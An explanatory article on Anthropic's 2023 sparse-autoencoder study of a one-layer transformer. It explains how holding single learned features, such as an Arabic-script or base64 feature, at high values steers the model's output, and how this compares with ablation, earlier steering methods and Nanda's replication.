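# Steering a one-layer transformer by activating features found with a sparse autoencoder

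## Before October 2023: neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this to a very small model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They first broke the model's internal activity down into thousands of learned "features", many of which respond to something specific, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They then held single features at a high value and looked at the text the model produced. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

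### The one-layer model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces of text it handles as single units. A token can be a word, part of a word or, in scripts such as Arabic, often one byte of a character. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

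Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a running sum. Each token position has a vector (a list of numbers), which they call the residual stream, and every component of the model takes its input from that vector and adds its result back to it. With only one layer there are four steps:

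1. A lookup table turns each token into a starting vector. In Anthropic's model this vector has 128 dimensions.
2. Attention moves information between positions, from earlier tokens to later ones. No other step lets the model use anything except the current token.
3. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get 512 numbers and replaces the negative ones with zero, an operation with the name ReLU. These 512 numbers are the activations of the layer's neurons. A second matrix, the output weights, turns them back into 128 numbers and adds those to the residual stream.
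4. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which gives the probabilities.

If $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream after attention and $\mathbf{x}$ the vector of 512 neuron activations, then, leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalisation),

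$$\text{logits} = W_{\text{unembed}}\,(\mathbf{r} + W_{\text{down}}\,\mathbf{x}).$$

Apart from that rescaling, the map from neurons to logits is linear. We can therefore calculate, to a good approximation, which tokens become more likely when $\mathbf{x}$ is pushed in some direction, and by how much. This is one reason Bricken and colleagues chose a single layer. They also point out that a model this linear is a favourable place to look for linear features, so the results may carry over less well to deeper models.

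The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. That is a lot of text for such a small model. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a researcher from another team, estimates that it has about 13 million parameters, only some 200,000 of which lie outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Bricken and colleagues deliberately overtrained the model because they suspected that this would give cleaner internal representations. They also trained a second copy from a different random start, and they call the two models A and B.

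### Why single neurons were poor units

Most neurons in the Anthropic model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Studying the model neuron by neuron therefore mostly fails, although this approach works for some neurons in some networks. One of the 512 neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. We can infer little about the text from knowing that this neuron is active, and forcing it to be active would presumably push the model towards all four at once. This neuron is not unusual. One of the paper's authors rated neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which, on a scale that ends at 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even guess what it stood for.

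A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of neuron activations, spread over many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, one active feature looks like slight activity in many others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, few are active at the same time and there is little interference.

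Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that tiny networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks.

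Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favors it even though there is no superposition. Together with experiments on sparsely activating models, this persuaded the team to stop trying to build a model with monosemantic neurons and instead decompose an ordinary one after training.

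The hypothesis is still unproven for large language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. The review adds that methods like Anthropic's can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. More recent work has also partly restored the case for studying neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 sets of features from transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to imitate an MLP layer. In late layers, a substantial share of the active features closely matched individual neurons, and the features without such a match varied more from one training run to the next. Bricken and colleagues had also looked for matching neurons in their small model. The neuron whose activity best tracks their Arabic-script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which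 Arabic is only a small part.

### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few feature directions from a long list. An observer has only the 512 numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ and must recover both the list and the strength of each feature on each token. This problem generally has no unique solution because it has more unknowns than equations, but it becomes solvable if only a few of the strengths are nonzero on any one token.

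A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such a solution. It has two parts. The encoder computes the strengths, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ holds one strength per feature, never below zero, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature in the 512-dimensional space, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

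$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$. Every active feature adds to the penalty, so training favors reconstructing each vector from few features. A larger $\lambda$ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction worse. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

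More powerful algorithms for this problem exist, and the team tried several. They chose the autoencoder partly because it works on very large datasets. The reason more relevant to steering is that a stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot extract. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be roughly the same.

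To get training data, Bricken and colleagues ran model A on 40 million passages from the Pile and recorded the 512 neuron activations at 250 tokens in each. Training used just over 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion vectors, each only once. At four points early in training, they looked for features that had stopped firing and restarted them on inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

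The team trained dictionaries of many sizes, from 512 features to 131,072. Most of their analysis concerns one run, labeled A/1, which has 4,096 features, or eight for every neuron. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of these features never fired and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team set both groups aside, leaving 3,636. Each feature's label adds a number to the run's label, so the Arabic-script feature is A/1/3450.

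Both terms of the loss depend only on the MLP activations, so training the autoencoder does not involve the model's output weights, unembedding matrix or logits. A dictionary could in principle score very well with directions that affect the model's predictions in no sensible way, or hardly at all. Bricken and colleagues could therefore treat a feature's effect on the output as a check on the dictionary.

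### Earlier interventions

Researchers had overwritten parts of language models to change their output before 2023. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a type of model that preceded the transformer, to predict 82 million Amazon reviews one byte at a time. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. Applying a threshold to that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all the units.

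Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 for every step while the network generated text. At +1 it wrote reviews from happy customers ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it mostly wrote complaints about broken or missing goods. The negative setting was less reliable, and its reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. They present a page of random samples but don't report how often the method worked. Their experiment is still the closest precedent for Anthropic's, although they were lucky enough to find their concept in a single unit.

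A second approach adds a vector to the residual stream instead of changing individual units. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, on pairs of contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They recorded the residual stream at one layer for each prompt and subtracted one record from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen coefficient and added it to the residual stream at the same layer while the model ran on another prompt. Without this addition, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult; with it, the model continued with a declaration of love.

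About 2% of ordinary continuations of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" contained a word related to weddings. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised this to more than 90% and barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The 90% figure comes from one topic and one prompt, and a single word like "bride" was enough to count as a success. Steering the model this way takes little compute and is evidently effective. It reveals less about how the model organises its representations, because the experimenter picks the direction by writing the prompts, and the vector contains everything that differs between them.

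The work closest to Anthropic's appeared in September 2023, weeks earlier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models with 6 and 24 layers. Both teams built on an idea that Lee Sharkey and two co-authors had published in an interim report. Cunningham and colleagues trained their autoencoders mainly on the residual stream and used far less data than Anthropic, about 10 million tokens according to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*.

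Their main causal test used short texts in which, for example, Alice and Bob visit a shop together and Alice then hands a snack to someone. The text breaks off before the name, and the right continuation is "Bob". They ran the model on a variant with "Vanessa" in Bob's place and saved the strength of every feature. Then they ran the original sentence and, at one layer, moved a few features from their own values to the saved ones. If $c_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the original run, $\bar{c}_j$ its strength in the variant and $\mathbf{f}_j$ its direction, the edit to the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ at each token is

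$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j,$$

where $F$ is the set of features to change. The question was how many features it takes before the model's predictions resemble those for the variant. Averaged over 50 examples, the sparse dictionaries got there with fewer features and smaller edits than principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data. A dictionary without the sparsity penalty showed no such advantage. In a separate case study the team switched off a feature that responds to apostrophes, and the logit that fell furthest was that of "s", the token one expects after an apostrophe in "let's".

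These dictionaries lost a good deal of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The method worked poorly on MLP layers, where so many features permanently stopped activating that a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could end up with fewer working features than neurons. Anthropic's team applied the method to the MLP layer with much more data and a way of restarting inactive features. They also generated text from the model while holding a feature at a high value, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had only measured how their edits changed the prediction of the next token.

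## October 2023: how a feature was held high and what the model wrote

Bricken and colleagues steered their one-layer model by fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model generated text, whatever the input. They call this pinning. They gave the model the start of a list, `1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10`, and pinned its Arabic-script feature at the highest value they had observed. The model continued with Arabic text instead of another number. When they pinned a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols, the model produced base64 text.

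The team admits it cherry-picked the features it studied most closely. A simple program can recognise Arabic script, which occupies known ranges of Unicode (the standard numbering of the world's characters), and base64, which has a fixed alphabet of 64 characters. Most features have no such test, and it would be hard to write one for text about fantasy games, for example.

### The Arabic-script feature

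Feature A/1/3450 responds to Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that use the Arabic script. To check how reliably it does so, the team built a detector that scores each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 600 times the share. That 81% is an average that rises with the feature's activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

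Some of the apparent errors come from the detector, which counts spaces and punctuation inside an Arabic passage as non-Arabic because other scripts use the same characters. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that such a weak model may sometimes misjudge the script, and that features the autoencoder had no room to learn may show up as weak activity in the ones it did learn. These doubts mostly concern low activations, whereas pinning holds the feature at the top of its range.

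The feature also misses some Arabic. The tokenizer splits many Arabic letters into two tokens of one byte each, so ث becomes `\xd8` followed by `\xab`. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second token, while another feature, A/1/3399, fires on the first. In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 also failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a third feature, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. Even so, the correlation between A/1/3450 and the detector over 40 million tokens is 0.74.

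No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the feature does. The team checked the 20 texts that most strongly activate each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. The feature's direction is spread across many neurons. 27 of them have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest by magnitude are negative, so strengthening the feature lowers the activations of the neurons most involved in it. Radford and colleagues could steer their review-writing network by fixing one unit, but this model had no such unit for Arabic script.

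### Three features for base64

Base64 appears in web pages and emails, and the string at the end of a YouTube link looks similar. The feature the team studied, A/1/2357, has a correlation of only 0.38 with a base64 detector. They attribute this mainly to the detector, which accepts almost any unusual run of letters and digits. That includes hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature (A/1/3817). The neuron that best tracks A/1/2357 has a correlation of 0.18 with it and also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

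The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, contains a single base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary with 4,096 features, three features cover the same ground:

- A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters.
- A/1/2364 fires mostly on digits.
- A/1/1544 fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text.

With 16,384 features there are many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

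The tokenizer can explain why digits have a separate feature. It encodes "89" in a base64 string as one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. This means that even in a random string, a lone digit helps predict the next token. Consistent with this, the digit feature favors nearly the same next tokens as the letter feature but has much lower weights for digits.

The third feature, A/1/1544, took more work to interpret. It activated strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. When the team decoded the texts that most strongly activate each of the three features, only the texts for A/1/1544 contained readable characters.

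The three features favor many of the same tokens, so pinning is a coarse test of what distinguishes them. If the model writes base64 with A/1/2357 pinned, this supports calling it a base64 feature. It is much weaker evidence for the narrower description "letters in base64", since pinning either of the others should produce similar-looking text.

### Holding the feature at a fixed value

The intervention repeats the same steps for every new token:

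1. Run the model on the text so far, up to and including the MLP layer's neurons. This gives the 512 activations $\mathbf{x}$.
2. Use the encoder to find the feature's current strength, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. On a list of numbers this should be zero or close to it for the Arabic-script feature.
3. Change $\mathbf{x}$ along the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by however much it takes to bring the strength to the chosen value $c$.
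4. Let the rest of the model run on the altered activations and draw the next token as usual.

Bricken and colleagues describe pinning only in words. They do write out a formula for ablation, which means setting a feature to zero to see which predictions get worse. It replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

(The printed version has $\mathbf{d}_j$, evidently a slip.) This removes everything the feature contributes. To pin the feature we then add back a contribution of strength $c$:

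$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

This second formula follows from the first but does not appear in the paper. Setting $c = 0$ gives ablation again. The formula also matches the edit that Cunningham and colleagues used, except that it changes one feature instead of several and sets it to a constant instead of a value saved from another sentence. The team's code could have worked slightly differently, for example by rebuilding $\mathbf{x}$ from the features alone, which would also discard whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

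The team set $c$ to the feature's maximum observed value, a strength that occurs in real text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) later held some features in a far larger model at five or ten times their maximum. Even at the observed maximum, though, the activations as a whole are unnatural, because real text hardly ever combines the pattern for a list of numbers with the strongest possible pattern for Arabic. The ReLU also keeps every neuron at zero or above, but adding a direction with large negative coefficients can push inactive neurons below zero. The remaining steps are nearly linear, so they still give a well-defined output for such a vector, but no such vector occurred in training.

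### From the feature to the next token

Since the map from neurons to logits is nearly linear, the change in the logits is

$$\Delta\text{logits} \approx \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\;\mathbf{d}_i\, W_{\text{down}}\, \pi\, L\, W_{\text{unembed}}.$$

The part after the bracket is the paper's own formula. It treats vectors as rows, so it reads from left to right:

- $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, 512 numbers long.
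- $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the output weights of the MLP layer. Multiplying by it gives the 128 numbers that one unit of the feature adds to the residual stream.
- $\pi$ subtracts the mean of those numbers, as layer normalisation does.
- $L$ is a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a fixed factor. It stands in for the rescaling in layer normalisation.
- $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the result into one number for each token in the vocabulary.

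These last numbers are the feature's logit weights. They give the amount by which one unit of the feature raises or lowers the logit of each token. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the weights have no natural zero, and the team shifts them to make the median weight zero. Only differences between tokens matter. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the weights of tokens $a$ and $b$, pinning changes their relative odds to

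$$\frac{P'(a)}{P'(b)} \approx \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\; e^{(c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))(w_a - w_b)}.$$

The logit weights of A/1/3450 form a large cluster around zero and a much smaller one far to the right. The small cluster consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help write them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which often form the first half of an Arabic letter. The base64 feature also has a second cluster, but the boundary is less sharp because many of its tokens have other uses. For example, "fr" is also an abbreviation for French.

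The large cluster seems to be mostly noise. In model B, the copy trained from a different random start, the matching Arabic feature's activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of A/1/3450, but its logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both features make Arabic tokens more likely, but their weights on other tokens differ. Bricken and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between features. This interference may do little harm in ordinary text, because it often affects tokens that the rest of the model has already made implausible. But pinning multiplies the noise by the same $c$ as the signal, so we should expect a pinned model to produce an occasional stray token.

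The approximation is least accurate for large $c$. Real layer normalisation divides the final vector by a measure of its spread, and a strong pin increases that spread. The logits therefore cannot keep rising in proportion to $c$, although the formula implies that they do.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the next item in the list should be a digit, and the model gives that digit a probability of 0.95 and an Arabic byte token a probability of 0.0001, so the digit is 9,500 times as likely. Suppose also that the Arabic feature's activation is zero and its logit weight is 1 higher for the Arabic token than for the digit.

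Pinning the feature at 5 multiplies the Arabic token's relative odds by $e^5$, about 148, but the digit is still 64 times as likely. Pinning it at 10 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which makes the Arabic token about 2.3 times as likely as the digit. The two tokens are equally likely at $c = \ln 9{,}500 \approx 9.2$.

The feature raises the logits of many Arabic tokens, and the model leaves the list if it samples any one of them. The last column of the table assumes fifty such tokens, each with the same probability and logit weight as the first.

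| Pinned value | Relative odds multiplied by | One Arabic token | Fifty Arabic tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 1 | Digit leads 9,500 to 1 | Digit leads 190 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 | Digit leads 64 to 1 | Digit leads 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | Arabic leads 2.3 to 1 | Arabic leads 116 to 1 |

Because the effect is exponential, a feature with sensible logit weights can leave the text unchanged at a moderate strength but take it over completely at twice that strength. This is a good reason to pin the feature at its maximum. It also means that a failure to steer at one value would be weak evidence about the feature.

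### Why the effect lasts

The pin must act at every step for the model to write a passage of Arabic. The paper does not say this, but it follows from the architecture. Attention, the only route between positions, comes before the MLP layer, so a change to the MLP activations at one position affects the prediction made there but cannot reach later positions. In a model with more layers, attention in the later layers could carry the change to later positions.

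Each Arabic token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next step, and the feature tends to activate on that token without being held high. Bricken and colleagues found self-exciting loops of this kind in their 512-feature dictionary. For example, the base64 feature raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", and when the model writes one of them, that token activates the feature again at the next step.

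As the text fills with Arabic, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ rises, so the difference $c - f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in the pinning formula shrinks and the pin contributes less. Other Arabic features also activate without any intervention. Later tokens therefore partly reflect the model continuing Arabic text as it normally would, and the first few tokens after the list are the clearest evidence of what the pinned feature does.

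Some loops involve more than one feature. To write a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, the model alternates between a feature that fires on words in capitals and one that fires on underscores. Writing HTML involves at least four features, which fire in turn on the opening of a tag, its name, its close and the white space that follows. The paper compares these loops to finite state automata, simple machines that step from one state to the next by fixed rules. Training taught the model to predict real text, not to use the loops as units, and the features follow one another because the patterns in real text do.

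Generating Arabic script also requires a loop of this kind. After the model writes `\xd8`, the first byte of a letter, it needs a second byte to finish the letter. Normally, A/1/3450 is inactive at that point and A/1/3399 is active. In Hebrew, a feature that fires on the first byte of a letter predicts the bytes that can complete it, and A/1/3399 presumably does the same for Arabic. Pinning keeps A/1/3450 at its maximum here too, and its logit weights strongly favor the start of another letter. Legible Arabic therefore probably depended on features other than the pinned one.

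### The samples

Activating the base64 feature made the model generate base64 text, and activating the Arabic-script feature produced Arabic text, according to Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), which reprints the paper. The team states more generally that text generated while a feature was pinned matched the team's interpretation of that feature. Anthropic, in its announcement of the work, presented features as "a targeted way to steer models".

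The evidence for this is a set of sample texts. As with Radford and colleagues' hammock reviews, the team gave no count of how often the method worked, and it did not report how the text changed as it raised the pinned value. These gaps matter less for Arabic, because only about one training token in 800 is in Arabic script and a list of numbers does not make Arabic a likely continuation. Even a few Arabic samples are therefore unlikely to be luck. The base64 result depends more on judgement, because nearly any jumble of letters and digits could be base64. The samples show what kind of text the model wrote, but they do not show that the Arabic made sense, which would be difficult for a model this small.

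The samples strengthen the case for the logit weights. Bricken and colleagues list three ways these weights could exaggerate a feature's role. The first two are that the weights might be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, and that the approximation of layer normalisation might be poor. Pinning tests both, because it runs the actual model with the feature at a strength it really reaches. The third is that the feature might be active only where other features make the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely, so that it changes almost nothing in ordinary text. Pinning the feature in the middle of a list of numbers cannot rule this out, since the feature is not normally active there.

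## Late 2023: whether the result shows that the model uses the feature

Bricken and colleagues used the pinned samples as part of an argument that the model uses the features. A sparse autoencoder can find patterns in any set of activations, and some of these patterns may come from the training text without affecting the model's predictions. For example, the unusual tokens in Arabic passages will leave a recognisable trace in the neurons whether or not the rest of the model uses it.

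The argument has four steps:

1. A feature learned from activations may reflect the data, the model or both.
2. The autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from the weights that turn them into predictions.
3. The feature's effect on the predictions nevertheless fits the text that activates it. The feature that fires on Arabic script makes Arabic tokens more likely.
4. Patterns in the text alone cannot produce this fit, so it must come from the model.

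This fairly modest conclusion means that the last part of the model turns the feature's direction into sensible predictions. The team takes "an agnostic position" on the separate question of whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. The reasoning seems sound if the fit is real, so most of the evidence concerns how good the fit is and how many features have it.

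### Removing the feature

Pinning did not show whether the Arabic feature matters in ordinary text, where other features might already determine the prediction. The team tested this directly by ablation. They ran the model on real passages, subtracted the contribution of A/1/3450 at every token and compared the new predictions with the originals. In one short passage where the feature was active throughout, removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop. In passages where the feature was about half as active, it also helped the model predict Arabic tokens, but by less. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

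Another example is the DNA feature, A/1/2937, which fires on the characters `'-` in `5'-TCT`, where 5' marks one end of a DNA strand. These characters are not DNA, but DNA usually follows them, and switching the feature off makes the model worse at predicting what comes next.

Ablating a feature shows that the model relies on it in ordinary use, while pinning shows that the feature can make the model produce the associated text even when nothing else in the context would prompt it.

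Pinning and ablation are also less independent in this model than they look. Because the output is nearly linear, both multiply the feature's logit weights by a number, $c - f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for pinning and $-f_i(\mathbf{x})$ for ablation. The paper lists inspection of the logit weights, ablation and pinning as three ways to check a feature's effects. If the logit weights are sensible, the other two will probably give sensible results as well, unless layer normalisation interferes. Ablation does test the feature under realistic conditions, since both the feature's strength and the competing predictions come from actual text.

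### Descriptions, and a model with shuffled weights

To test features beyond the cherry-picked ones, the team had Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, write short descriptions of them from examples of text. In a new session, Claude received a description and 100 tokens and had to judge whether each token would plausibly come after the feature fired. The feature promotes half of these tokens, and the rest were random. Claude's accuracy averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

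The 74% may overstate how well a feature's effects fit the text that activates it, because Claude also saw the tokens that each feature promotes and suppresses most when it wrote the descriptions. The team left the ten most promoted tokens out of the test and used roughly the next fifty, but these often resemble the first ten. If a description mentions base64, Claude could have inferred this as much from tokens like "zf" and "mF" as from the text. The neurons' descriptions had the same advantage, so the 16-point gap between features and neurons is more informative than the 74%.

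As a control, the team shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the same numbers but destroys any structure learned in training. On the token test, the new features had a median score of 50%, no better than guessing. Bricken and colleagues call this "unsurprising". With the output weights in random order, no feature can favor sensible tokens, whatever text it responds to. Few people would have doubted what the control confirms, that sensible effects require trained output weights.

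In a second, more informative test, Claude used the descriptions to predict where each feature would fire. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real ones. Many of the shuffled model's features fire on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", which makes them very easy to describe. The others fire on arbitrary-looking subsets of contexts such as code, and they score about as badly as neurons. A dictionary can evidently contain many features with clear descriptions even when the model has learned nothing, which is a good reason to base the argument on how the features affect the output.

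### The second model and the share of the loss

Like the Arabic feature, whose best match in model B has a correlation of 0.91, several other features have close matches there. The correlation is 0.92 for both the DNA and Hebrew features and 0.85 for the base64 feature. These are some of the clearest features, and the median correlation for all the features in A/1 is lower, at 0.72. When the team matched neurons instead, the median was 0.46.

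The Arabic feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The match is weaker evidence about whether features reflect the model or the data, because both models learned from the same text and would share any pattern that came from it.

Comparing the features' effects helps more, but the correlation between their logit weights can mislead. A/1/3949 and its counterpart in model B both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One, and their activations have a correlation of 0.98. Their logit weights are negatively correlated, but both features strongly promote the full stop, which is the right next token in citations such as "pone.0082392". Their effects differ only on tokens that were already implausible.

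To ignore such tokens, the team multiplied a feature's activation at each token $t_j$ by its logit weight $v$ for the token that actually came next:

$$a_{ij} = f_i(t_j)\; v_{i,\,t_{j+1}}.$$

Pairs of features with similar activations generally also had similar scores on this measure. Matching features in the two models therefore help predict the same tokens, which similar activations alone would not show.

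All of this concerns features one at a time. For the dictionary as a whole, the team measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions it preserves. Let $L$ be the loss of the intact model (how badly it predicts text), $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with all MLP activations set to zero, and $L_{\text{dict}}$ the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations. The share recovered is

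$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dict}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L}.$$

When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the MLP activations, the A/1 dictionary preserves 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, and the dictionary with 131,072 features preserves 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advise taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of features, so each further gain would require more and more of them. They also don't believe that every feature is interpretable or responds to only one thing.

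In an appendix, they add that setting the layer to zero may be an especially bad baseline, which would make the percentage an overestimate. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. A more basic problem is that the 512 neurons recover 100% of the loss by definition, although most of them are uninterpretable. A high percentage shows that the dictionary preserves information the model uses, but it is little evidence that the features are the right units.

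### What pinning rules out

The MLP layer has 512 neurons, but it adds its result to a residual stream with only 128 dimensions. A linear map from 512 dimensions to 128 must send at least 384 independent directions to zero, so changing the activations along any of these directions has no effect on the output. Layer normalisation removes at least one more dimension by subtracting the mean, so at most 127 dimensions of the layer's activity can affect the logits. The effects of several thousand features share these dimensions, which helps explain why the logit weights are so noisy.

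The autoencoder's loss treats all 512 dimensions alike, so a feature could track Arabic script perfectly yet lie only in directions that don't affect the model's output. Pinning such a feature would have no effect on the samples, but the samples changed, which rules this out for the features the team pinned.

A random direction in the 512-dimensional space has on average a quarter of its squared length in the 128 dimensions that the output weights preserve, so pinning almost any direction hard enough should change the text. A change alone is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature. The stronger evidence is that the Arabic feature produced Arabic and the base64 feature produced base64.

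It would therefore have helped to pin other directions for comparison, but the paper describes no such test with either neurons or random directions. Pinning the neuron closest to the Arabic feature would probably not have produced much Arabic, judging by its logit weights. The tokens it most promotes include many Russian and Korean ones, and its weights on Arabic tokens are only very slightly positive overall. The neuron closest to the base64 feature mainly promotes non-base64 tokens, such as filename endings.

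A more demanding comparison would use the average activation on Arabic text minus the average on other text. This direction requires no autoencoder, and it might well have steered the model to Arabic too. Researchers later made comparisons with simpler directions in larger models.

### Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment on the paper. One of them, Neel Nanda, repeated the central experiment in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), using an open-source one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. The model uses GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

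Nanda concluded that the core results seem to replicate. Excluding features that almost never fire, 6 of the first 8 seemed interpretable. Nanda did not present this as a rigorous study, and with a sample of eight, the true share of interpretable features could plausibly be between about 35% and 97%. The features Nanda examined include one for words in title case and one for the phrase "and I". About 92% of the ordinary features were spread across many neurons, consistent with what Anthropic's team found for Arabic script.

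One large difference was that about 60% of Nanda's features almost never fired, while in A/1 only 7% were ultra-rare and 4% never fired. Nanda's simpler method of restarting inactive features may explain part of this difference. Oddly, the encoder used nearly the same direction to detect all of Nanda's rare features, and a second autoencoder trained from another random start found that direction again. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant.

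Nanda's summary of the replication supports the claim that the features are interpretable, but it does not mention steering, so it does not provide a second test of pinning.

Two of Nanda's measurements still help interpret the pinning result. The first showed that a significant part of each feature's direction lay among the directions that have no effect, which make up at least three quarters of the dimensions in this model as well. Nanda suggested training autoencoders on the MLP layer's output instead, so that they would not use capacity on activity that cannot affect the model's predictions.

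The other measurement compares the direction the encoder uses to detect a feature with the direction the decoder uses to rebuild it. Their median cosine similarity was only 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Pinning a feature at a high value mostly tests the decoder's direction, because the experimenter adds that direction to the activations. Ablation tests both, because the amount it subtracts depends on how strongly the encoder detects the feature.

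### Features as directions in logit space

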